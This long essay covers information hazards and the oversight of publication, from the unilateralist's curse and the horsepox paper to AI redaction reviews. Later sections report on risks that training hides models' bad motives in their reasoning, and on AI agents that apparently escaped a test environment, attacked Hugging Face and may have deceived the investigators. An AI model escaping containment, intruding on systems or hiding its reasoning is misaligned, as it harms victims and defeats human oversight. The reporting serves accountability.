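Deliberation is the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider. It isn't always possible, because the people who have a finding may not know of each other, and telling others about it may be the act in dispute. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

A researcher who can't talk to the others who have the same information can still allow for their existence. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem. The winner has usually overestimated the item's value the most, so a sensible bidder offers less to compensate. Likewise, a researcher about to publish can ask what the information is probably worth if everyone else who has it decided to keep quiet.

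Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the apparent benefit should be before anyone publishes, using a version of the model in which harmful and beneficial results are equally common. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If four people follow this rule, the chance that at least one of them publishes a result with a true value of −1 drops from 50% to about 9%. At least one of them would still publish a result with a true value of +1 about 94% of the time. The rule is hard to apply because each person has to know roughly how many others could publish, and a biologist often has no idea how many laboratories have the same result.

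The remaining remedy is to let somebody else decide. Researchers who do this can keep their own opinion of the paper, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In the model, even letting the tallest person decide would work, because more people would no longer mean more chances to publish. Bostrom and colleagues prefer rules that people might accept, such as following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, a researcher can try to guess how it would have gone.

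Putting publication to a vote doesn't settle who should vote. A vote limited to people who could publish leaves out everyone who would suffer from a mistake. It also leaves out scientists who avoided the research because they thought it was too dangerous, so the remaining voters will tend to favour the research.

One objection to deferring to the majority is that much progress has come from people who ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember rebels' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting strong pressure to obey authority.

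That last point is the best guide to when researchers should defer. Scientists get credit for publishing first, so they are already under pressure to release their findings, and the curse adds to it. An employee with evidence of misconduct risks being fired, which already favours silence, and asking them to defer to colleagues would strengthen that bias. Ellsberg's documents were also an ordinary secret, which many people outside the government would have wanted to read. The case for deferring is much stronger when a finding could hurt nearly everyone.

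### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on how they made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out decades earlier. The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work as a possible step towards a new smallpox vaccine, according to *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018).

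The paper had more scrutiny than most. Noyce and Evans, who did the experiments, wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they had told the World Health Organization about their interest in the subject, obtained their institution's approval and commissioned a legal review. They also asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper on their experiments, and used the advice in the final version. The virologist Volker Thiel then handled it as academic editor for *PLOS ONE*.

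Other journals had declined the horsepox paper before one published it. Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggested that its publication might be a case of the unilateralist's curse. Authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so the most permissive journal determines whether it gets published. If each of five journals independently had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, an author who tried them in turn would have a 67% chance of publishing it. But the rejections are weak evidence that the horsepox paper was harmful, since journals reject most papers for reasons unrelated to danger.

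The critics challenged both the assessment of the risks and the claimed benefits. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publishing the method made it technically easier to recreate smallpox and that the claimed benefits didn't justify this. He wanted more openness and stricter oversight for any experiment that could increase the risk of a pandemic. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

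Noyce and Evans replied that talented scientists could already learn what they needed from earlier papers. They said the work was still difficult and took advanced training and facilities that few people have. They thought governments should control dangerous viruses instead of the knowledge of how to make them, and pointed out that possessing the smallpox virus is a crime in Canada. They hoped the technique would help researchers design better vaccines and cancer treatments.

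Other specialists were less alarmed than Inglesby. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) used the dispute to examine how hard it is to forecast what a discovery will lead to. In a sentence they corrected a month later, they judged that the disputed paper might give extra instruction only to experienced people, because much of the information was already in print. This is only partly reassuring, because Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most the experienced people who couldn't quite have worked out the method themselves.

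The editors who commented mostly tried to organise the debate. *PLOS Pathogens* printed four opinions, including one from the authors, one from Thiel and one from Inglesby. Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced them as balanced and differing perspectives. Imperiale, introducing two commentaries in another journal, asked whether anyone should have made the virus at all, but by then it was too late for the answer to affect that decision.

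The review's one clear weakness was that it depended on the authors' goodwill. Noyce and Evans asked the Canadian agencies for their opinion, but less conscientious authors might not have. A standing rule requiring authors to ask would have been better, even if the agencies had reached the same conclusion.

### Authors and their colleagues

An author usually understands a result before anyone else and can decide not to write it up. But the author also has the most to gain from publication and may not notice the danger. *Dual-Use Quickscan* presents an online tool for life scientists to assess their own research, and warns that their awareness of dual-use problems still needs continuous attention. A questionnaire can prompt an author to consider a danger, but the answers will still reflect the author's blind spots.

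Colleagues can catch some of these mistakes, and an author can consult two or three privately. Navaie's committee is a formal version of this. Colleagues from the same laboratory are a poor choice because they have similar training and may share credit for the work. The earlier calculation about correlated errors suggests choosing advisers who would be wrong for different reasons, such as a virologist, a public health official and someone who studies attackers.

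### Journals

An editor sees the finished paper and may be less enthusiastic about it than the author. In 2003, after two controversial papers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for easily misused information and to seek outside advice about it. Satyanarayana goes further, listing the principle that editors should consider changing or refusing a paper when its potential harm outweighs its benefit to society.

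Few journals seem to have prepared for that decision. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences contacted a random sample of 400 life-science journals.

| Survey result | Journals |
|---|---|
| Contacted | 400 |
| Replied | 155 (39%) |
| Had a written dual-use policy | 7.7% of those that replied, or 12 |
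| Had reviewed a dual-use paper in the past five years | 5.8% of those that replied, or 9 |

Journals that had thought about the issue may have been more likely to reply. If none of the journals that didn't reply had a policy, the true share was 3%. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The low number of reviews is also hard to interpret, since an editor who doesn't know what to look for will report few cases.

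The survey is now old, but in 2021 *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* still found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies. Journals that do review such papers nearly always publish them. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors usually ask for more details about laboratory safety and security, and often add an editorial explaining why the research is useful.

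A journal's refusal has little effect if the author can publish elsewhere or post the paper online. Journals would achieve more by agreeing on a common standard and telling each other about refusals, but authors might fairly see a shared list of rejected papers as a blacklist. Anyone who obtained the list would also learn which papers editors considered dangerous.

### Funders

A funder can act before there is a result to argue about, and can stop an experiment by not paying for it. In 2005 three large British funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, adopted procedures for reviewing grant applications for research that could be misused. But *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that there was little public explanation, in Britain or elsewhere, of how anyone carried out such reviews.

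But funders have to predict what an experiment will find, and they cannot control research that somebody else pays for. A private company funded the horsepox work, so an American rule for federal grants would not have applied to it.

### American rules since 2024

The United States relies mainly on its power as a funder. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined earlier rules on dual-use research with rules on pathogens that scientists had made more capable of causing a pandemic. In January 2025 NIH explained how it would apply the policy to its grants. It barred federal money for either kind of research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

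In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for what his executive order called dangerous gain-of-function research. The following month, NIH announced that it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest, according to a University of Maine research compliance page.

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It forbids federal funding for research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Agencies can still pay for research that only might do this, after the following steps:

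1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal could meet the definition, and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution compare the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single national review body, independent of the applicants, makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
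4. The agency decides whether to pay.

The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared harmless. Scientists who discover during a project that they may be doing forbidden research must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy is much less strict about publication. Under it, journals "should consider" setting up reviews for potentially dangerous papers, and editors could examine such papers more closely than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and say whether the institution's committee reviewed the work. So the government decides which experiments to fund but mostly lets editors decide whether to publish the results.

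The U.S. government has some indirect influence over what authors publish. It lists an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous. A scientist's safety plan can include notifying a publisher before submitting a paper and managing how information is shared, and an agency can make these steps a condition of the grant. Depending on how agencies use this power, it could conflict with NSDD-189, which was meant to keep ordinary funded research free of informal limits.

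The policy doesn't prohibit research done entirely on computers unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, though officials will monitor work that combines biology and AI. It doesn't yet cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money. It encourages these institutions to follow similar procedures, and failing to do so could affect their future funding. A government working group will consider how to regulate private research.

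ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, objected that the prohibited categories were too broad and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the national review body. Much will depend on the detailed guidance, which the policy required within 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the 120-day figure and kept all the flagged projects on hold in the meantime.

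### Letting the government decide

Unlike authors and journals, a government can consult intelligence about real attackers, as the biosecurity board did in 2012, and punish people who ignore its decision. But officials may want to hide their own failures, and they have less reason than scientists to care about the benefits of open research.

In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Every government that knew the mechanism had kept it secret, but the magazine's staff had pieced it together and thought that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. The government won a temporary order. Its case weakened when some of the supposed secrets turned up in a students' encyclopedia, and the magazine published the article. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of unilateral action but say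 it may be too soon to judge whether publication did more harm than good.

National control also moves the unilateralist's curse from researchers to governments. If 20 countries can each permit a dangerous paper, the one whose officials view it most favorably is the most likely to do so. An author whose government refuses permission may have a collaborator abroad who can seek it there.

These candidates suit different stages. Funders are best placed to stop an experiment whose danger is obvious in advance. When a result is unexpected, the author and a few outside advisers are better placed to decide because they can act quickly, and a journal can then check that they reviewed it. Giving each of them a separate veto would create the reverse curse, in which one overly cautious reviewer can block work that should be published, so it would be better for later reviewers to see the earlier reasoning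 and overrule it only with new evidence.

### Kosoy's call for shared guidelines

AI safety researchers have no equivalent of the national review body, and they can share most of their results without a journal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that they should agree on a common policy about which results to publish and what to do with the others. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve this alone, because doing so takes knowledge of how technology develops as well as of AI. Some organisations might have had internal rules, but they weren't comparing them, and policies that each look sensible in isolation can still produce a bad result for everyone.

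Kosoy expected safe AI to come from a broad collective effort, so she thought most results should be public, at least until one group was close to building it alone. She thought some results might be worth publishing even if they brought powerful AI closer. She also thought researchers should usually avoid starting work they wouldn't be able to publish.

One commenter doubted that anybody could write useful rules in advance, since a new insight is by definition unexpected, but still wanted researchers to talk to several senior colleagues before publishing. This would be an improvement, because the decision would no longer fall to the individual with the laxest standards. It would still fall to the organisation with the laxest standards, so the unilateralist's curse would remain between organisations.

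Kosoy replied that guidelines could at least direct attention to the right questions. She suggested rating a result by how much it contributes to something that powerful AI still lacks, how close it is to a practical method, and how surprising it is. A list of what powerful AI still lacks might itself be dangerous to publish, though. A secret list would be safer, but outsiders couldn't debate it and many researchers couldn't follow it.

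Another participant objected that alignment researchers shouldn't decide what to hide from the wider AI field without consulting it. Kosoy answered that she wanted to withhold results from that field because she considered most of its work harmful. Her answer is consistent, but it limits what the guidelines could achieve. Researchers would follow them voluntarily and gain greater trust by doing so. The guidelines wouldn't bind the much larger number of people who might find the same result and see no reason to hide it.

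### Ruthenis's rule

Even people who share Kosoy's aims disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, proposed in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* that if a colleague tells you something they consider dangerous, you shouldn't pass it on, even if you think the danger is imaginary.

Ruthenis points out that nobody knows whose account of AI risk is correct, and that the correct one probably looks silly to most people. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, either the information that is actually dangerous will leak, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

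Taken literally, the rule would let anyone silence anyone else. Ruthenis imagines a stranger who announces in the street that birds are a dangerous secret and that you must never mention them again. The rule therefore exempts anything you already knew or later discover through your own research. Being told a secret then shouldn't make you any more likely to spread it, so other people can safely confide in you. Ruthenis admits that this isn't quite true, because a half-forgotten hint may steer you towards the discovery.

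A commenter objected that the rule seemed to give the most worried person a veto. If Alice describes her research to you and Bob, and Bob thinks it is dangerous, you might have to keep quiet even though Bob had nothing to do with the research. Some people think nearly everything is dangerous. If 100 people in a field each have a 5% chance of wrongly seeing danger in a harmless result, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will object.

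Ruthenis agreed that the wording was ambiguous and that only the person who told you the secret should count. Under the corrected rule, if someone tells you something they consider dangerous, you must keep it to yourself until the date you would have learned it without them. Bob has no say over Alice's work, and Alice can restrict only what you learned because of her. Another participant had suggested much the same limit, with a week's silence for an idea you would have found yourself in a week.

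That answers most of the objection, but Alice keeps a veto over criticism of her own idea. The rule forbids the researcher in Ruthenis's first example from publishing a refutation of a claim that a colleague considers dangerous. A mistaken fear could persist for years among people who have each heard it in confidence. The listener also never agreed to the terms, and nobody can be very sure when they would have discovered something on their own. It would be fairer for Alice to ask before she explains the idea, and for both of them to name a third person who can hear the counterargument.

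## Can the public check a decision to keep something secret?

If a laboratory announces that a discovery is too dangerous to publish, outsiders need to know who could misuse it and what benefits the public is missing to judge that decision. Most of the evidence on both points is in the unpublished work. A laboratory hiding an embarrassing mistake could make the same announcement, so the announcement alone is poor evidence of real danger.

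Knowing how many findings a company withholds doesn't help the public much either. Suppose a company has 100 unpublished findings, of which 10 would help an attacker and 20 would only embarrass the company. An honest company would withhold only the 10 dangerous findings, but if it also hid half of the embarrassing ones, it would withhold 20. Outsiders who see only the total can't tell whether the company is dishonest or has 20 dangerous findings.

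Jessica Taylor described the same problem in cults, whose leaders often tell followers that they aren't ready for certain information. The followers would need that information to judge the leader, including the leader's claim that ignorance is good for them, so a leader who withholds it becomes effectively unaccountable. Taylor didn't think withholding was always wrong, but she thought it required a lot of trust. She was writing mainly about self-harming information, but the problem is just as bad when a laboratory claims to be protecting everyone.

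### How the label can hide wrongdoing

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post thought wrongdoers could exploit the two competing meanings of "infohazard". Under Bostrom's broad definition, a murderer could correctly call his phone's location history an infohazard, because it might convict him. But many listeners assume that an infohazard is something everyone should want to keep quiet.

The commenter's main example was a church official who says it would be an infohazard for churchgoers to learn that a priest molested children 20 years ago. The official claims that nobody should hear the news because it would break people's hearts and make them lose their faith. If someone objects, he switches to the much weaker claim that the news would cause distress and needs careful handling, then returns to the original claim once the objector has left. The commenter wanted people to treat the word "infohazard",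 when used without explanation, as meaning "information that I want suppressed", so that anyone using it would have to give reasons.

Another participant doubted that this would help, because a wrongdoer would switch to whichever word sounded best. A new word that clearly meant "harmful to the community" would suit the church official just as well. Telling people that their vocabulary makes them look corrupt is also a weak argument against what they say. The first commenter conceded that people can make such excuses without the word, but thought the word made the excuses easier to make and to deny.

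The second participant was probably right about the word. Whatever the official calls the information, his argument fails because many churchgoers, especially parents, would want everyone to know. The demand for reasons is still a good one, and it applies equally to people who never say "infohazard".

### Harm or embarrassment

A useful test is whether releasing the information would help third parties do harm, or would only embarrass the holder or cost it money. To pass the test, the holder has to say who the third parties are and what the release would let them do that they can't do now. Applying the test to each part of a document separately helps, because many documents contain both kinds of information.

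Suppose an AI company finds that a certain way of phrasing a request gets its model to help with a weapon, and launches the model after an incomplete fix. The company should leave the phrasing and the model's answer out of its safety report because they would help an attacker. But the report should include when managers learned of the problem and their decision to launch anyway, since those facts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, even though the company may badly want to hide them.

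After a security breach, publishing stolen passwords or details of unrepaired flaws could help other attackers. Announcing the breach and listing the people affected mostly helps the victims, who can change their passwords or watch for fraud. The case for keeping a flaw secret weakens once the company has repaired it everywhere, because a technical account is then much less useful to attackers and can still teach defenders something.

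Publishing a trade secret would cost its owner money, but in most cases it wouldn't help anyone hurt the public. The owner may have every right to keep it secret, but should call it a trade secret. An AI company's training methods are harder to classify. Tamsin Leake believes that faster AI progress endangers everybody, and on that view a method that helps a competitor is also dangerous. A company that withholds a method to protect both its profits and the public should state both reasons. Outsiders can then check the safety reason by looking at whether the company also withholds dangerous methods that it would profit from publishing.

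Some information is both harmful and embarrassing. If a company's safeguards are easy to get around, revealing this would humiliate the company and also be an attention hazard. The company could reasonably tell a regulator at once and the public after fixing the safeguards. A bigger weakness of the test is that whoever holds the information may be the only one able to apply it, since nobody else has read the material.

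### Rules, reasons and logs

Outsiders can get some evidence without seeing the secret. A company can publish the rule it follows, as Conjecture did, along with the reason for each decision. Readers can then criticise the rule and notice decisions that plainly break it. But they can't check the facts behind a decision, so a dishonest company could cite a sensible rule, such as "We withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon", to hide a bad test result.

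A public log of restrictions, such as the one Navaie proposes, also shows how often a company uses its rule. Each entry can have an expiry date, after which the restriction lapses unless someone renews it and explains why. This keeps material from staying secret just because everyone forgot about it. For a pathogen recipe, as for the flawed lock, the date should prompt a new decision rather than automatic publication.

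Outsiders can look for suspicious patterns in a company's log of restrictions. If the company uses the same sentence to explain renewing 48 of its 50 restrictions, it probably isn't reviewing them carefully. All 48 might still be justified, though, and the log contains only the restrictions the company chose to enter.

### Proving later what a company knew

The cryptographic hash that lets an author claim credit for an unpublished paper can also hold a company to account. Cryptographers call this use a commitment. It works as follows:

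1. The company writes a memo describing the danger it has found and why it is withholding the details.
2. It adds a long random number to the memo and calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the hash, with the date.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the memo and the random number. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

The random number stops people from guessing the memo. Without it, if the memo said only "high risk" or "low risk", an outsider could calculate the hash of each phrase and see which one matched. With a random number of 128 binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions of each phrase, far too many to try.

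A match proves that the memo existed by the published date and that nobody has changed a word since. If a company claimed in 2029 that nobody could have foreseen a danger in 2026, its memo might show that someone had. But a match doesn't prove that the memo was honest or complete. The company could have committed to two memos, one calling the risk serious and the other dismissing it, and later revealed whichever looked better.

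To prevent that, the company could make one numbered commitment for each entry in its log and promise to reveal every memo by a fixed date. Outsiders would then notice if the company withheld one. The company could still refuse to reveal it, so a court or regulator should hold a copy. Hashing each paragraph separately would also let the company release the harmless paragraphs first and prove that they came from the original memo.

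### Outsiders who read the unredacted text

Outsiders learn much more if someone they trust can read the secret material, even if only part of it. The company that withheld 20 findings did so for 10 of them only to avoid embarrassment. A reviewer who reads five of the 20 at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one of those 10. If only one of the 20 was improperly withheld, the chance of finding it drops to 25%. If the company picks the five, it can show the reviewer only findings that are really dangerous.

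In October 2025 Anthropic tried this with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not zero. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

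METR read the report both with and without its redactions. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four things:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for removing it
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any of the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

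The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research. Each redaction was visible in the published text, and METR confirmed that there were no hidden ones. METR thought the balance was reasonable and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. The only redactions that affected its assessment concerned differences between models, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into the newer one. At METR's suggestion, the public version described what kind of information had been redacted there.

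Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons, but its explanation was mostly about competitors, who could have learned how Anthropic built its models. By the harm-or-embarrassment test, at least some of the removed text was therefore a trade secret rather than a danger to the public. Readers couldn't tell how much, because METR discussed the redactions as a group. Labeling each redaction with its reason would solve this without revealing the text.

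The review's most valuable result came from a follow-up question. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning might teach a model to hide a bad motive instead of abandoning it. Anthropic first replied that its training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have discovered that mistake.

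METR had no direct way to verify the estimate of computing power, and it couldn't publish the checklist answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an outside reader's response, praised the redaction scheme and said the interview helped address the worry that companies might lie about safety testing. But one interview is weak evidence that a company is telling the truth. If each interview had a 30% chance of revealing a false answer, ten would have a 97% chance.

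METR's staff acknowledged that they had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that a determined developer could probably have gamed the review. Anthropic also had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

### The terms of access

METR has had different rights in its other reviews. It again read unredacted text when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. When OpenAI wanted advice on safety tests for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, the agreement required METR to submit its post for OpenAI's "review and approval", as METR (2025) disclosed at the top of the post.

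METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies no longer had to approve the whole report. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company expecting a bad result has the strongest reason to leave quietly, so the companies that stay may look safer than the industry as a whole.

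### The Hugging Face investigation

The hardest test of outside review so far followed an attack in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until about a week later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the order of events:

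| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

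Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what they could see.

| Material | What the investigators got | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what agents did and how they reasoned | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted, though most seemed to lack a little of the agent's activity | No more than 30 word-for-word extracts of reasoning, plus paraphrases |
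| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Totals and selected examples |
| The main model involved | No access to the model itself | A description, with some details of its training and use removed |
| Other company data | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | What the two reports described |
| OpenAI's researchers | Conversations with nine of them | The investigators' account |

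The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later gave them a much broader one. To test the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Outsiders can use the same method to check whether a company has shown them only the convenient records.

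No human could have read all of those transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise them. The agents used a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors, expected there were others, and couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general account of the scope and terms of their work. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and they couldn't agree how to describe it, a statement at the front would have revealed that something was missing. The published statement says that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This arrangement lets a company protect details without letting it secretly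 remove the main finding, but it depends on the investigators' judgement of what is important.

Many of the marked cuts, including the limit on quoting the agents' reasoning, protected OpenAI's intellectual property. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that Hugging Face had asked for the full records. The article noted that OpenAI could remove passwords and details of exploitable flaws before releasing them. The harm-or-embarrassment test would support removing those details, but not withholding everything else as dangerous.

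The investigation's limited scope kept more from the public than the redactions did. The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes, and they covered events only up to 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer complained that OpenAI said very little about what happened next. After the attack, METR had called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

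METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It needs good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR said this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this access after serious incidents if companies wouldn't grant it.

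### A late report to Australia

In August 2026 OpenAI learned of a breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reported the breach to the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim noticed it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after finding the evidence. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had information that the government needed. A private warning to the portal's operator would have carried little risk of alerting other attackers. OpenAI may have needed some of the time to confirm what had happened, but it could have sent a preliminary warning and corrected it later.

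None of the methods for checking redactions would have helped during those weeks, because outsiders didn't know there was anything to check. They could have found out only if a rule had required a report within a fixed time, or if an employee had been willing to speak up.

### What California lets companies hide

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a reporting deadline for developers of the most powerful AI models and gives their employees some protection. The developers must publish reports about new models, and the largest must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

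The law accepts commercial cost as a reason for secrecy, alongside danger to the public. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the original for five years, so investigators can later compare the two versions. But the law doesn't require an independent review of redactions before publication, like the one METR did for Anthropic.

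Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a breach like the Australian one, and even if it did, the developer would report the breach to California.

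The public can't read these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The public therefore mostly has to trust the state to check on companies.

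### Whom the law protects

A whistleblower can alert the authorities without the company's permission and without publishing anything dangerous. SB 53 protects two groups of employees, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

| Who | What they can report with protection |
|---|---|
| Any employee | Violations of SB 53 |
| "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks as well, even if the company has broken no law |

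A catastrophic risk could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the statute published by Counsel Stack, covered employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Leaving newspapers off this list makes sense for a weapon recipe, but it is less helpful to an employee who thinks officials are ignoring a danger that the public could safely hear about.

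The special protection also wouldn't apply to an engineer outside the safety team who noticed a serious danger that broke no law. LawAI considers it ambiguous exactly who is covered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition narrow and criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. Employees may be unwilling to risk their careers by reporting a danger if they would have to go to court to find out whether the law covers them.

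SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The person who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These summaries make it harder for senior managers to claim they weren't told.

An official outside the company who receives a report has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that someone must be able to test a claim that a model could help make a biological weapon, and says the attorney general's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. Without such people, officials could leave a correct warning unread, or a mistaken one could cause needless alarm.

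Silence from employees is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When METR asked about whistleblowing during its 2025 review, Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its own safety policy on sabotage. But if ten people know about a problem and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 35% chance that nobody does.

### Sharing part of a risk model

All of these arrangements require someone to decide which parts of a document each audience should see. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses this decision for models that estimate how AI could lead to a catastrophe. Such a model lists the steps between a danger and the resulting harm, and assigns a number to each. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who left many of their questions open.

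Participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would also see detailed scenarios and numbers. Some wanted each organisation's access to depend on its security clearance or legal duties. Participants also suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

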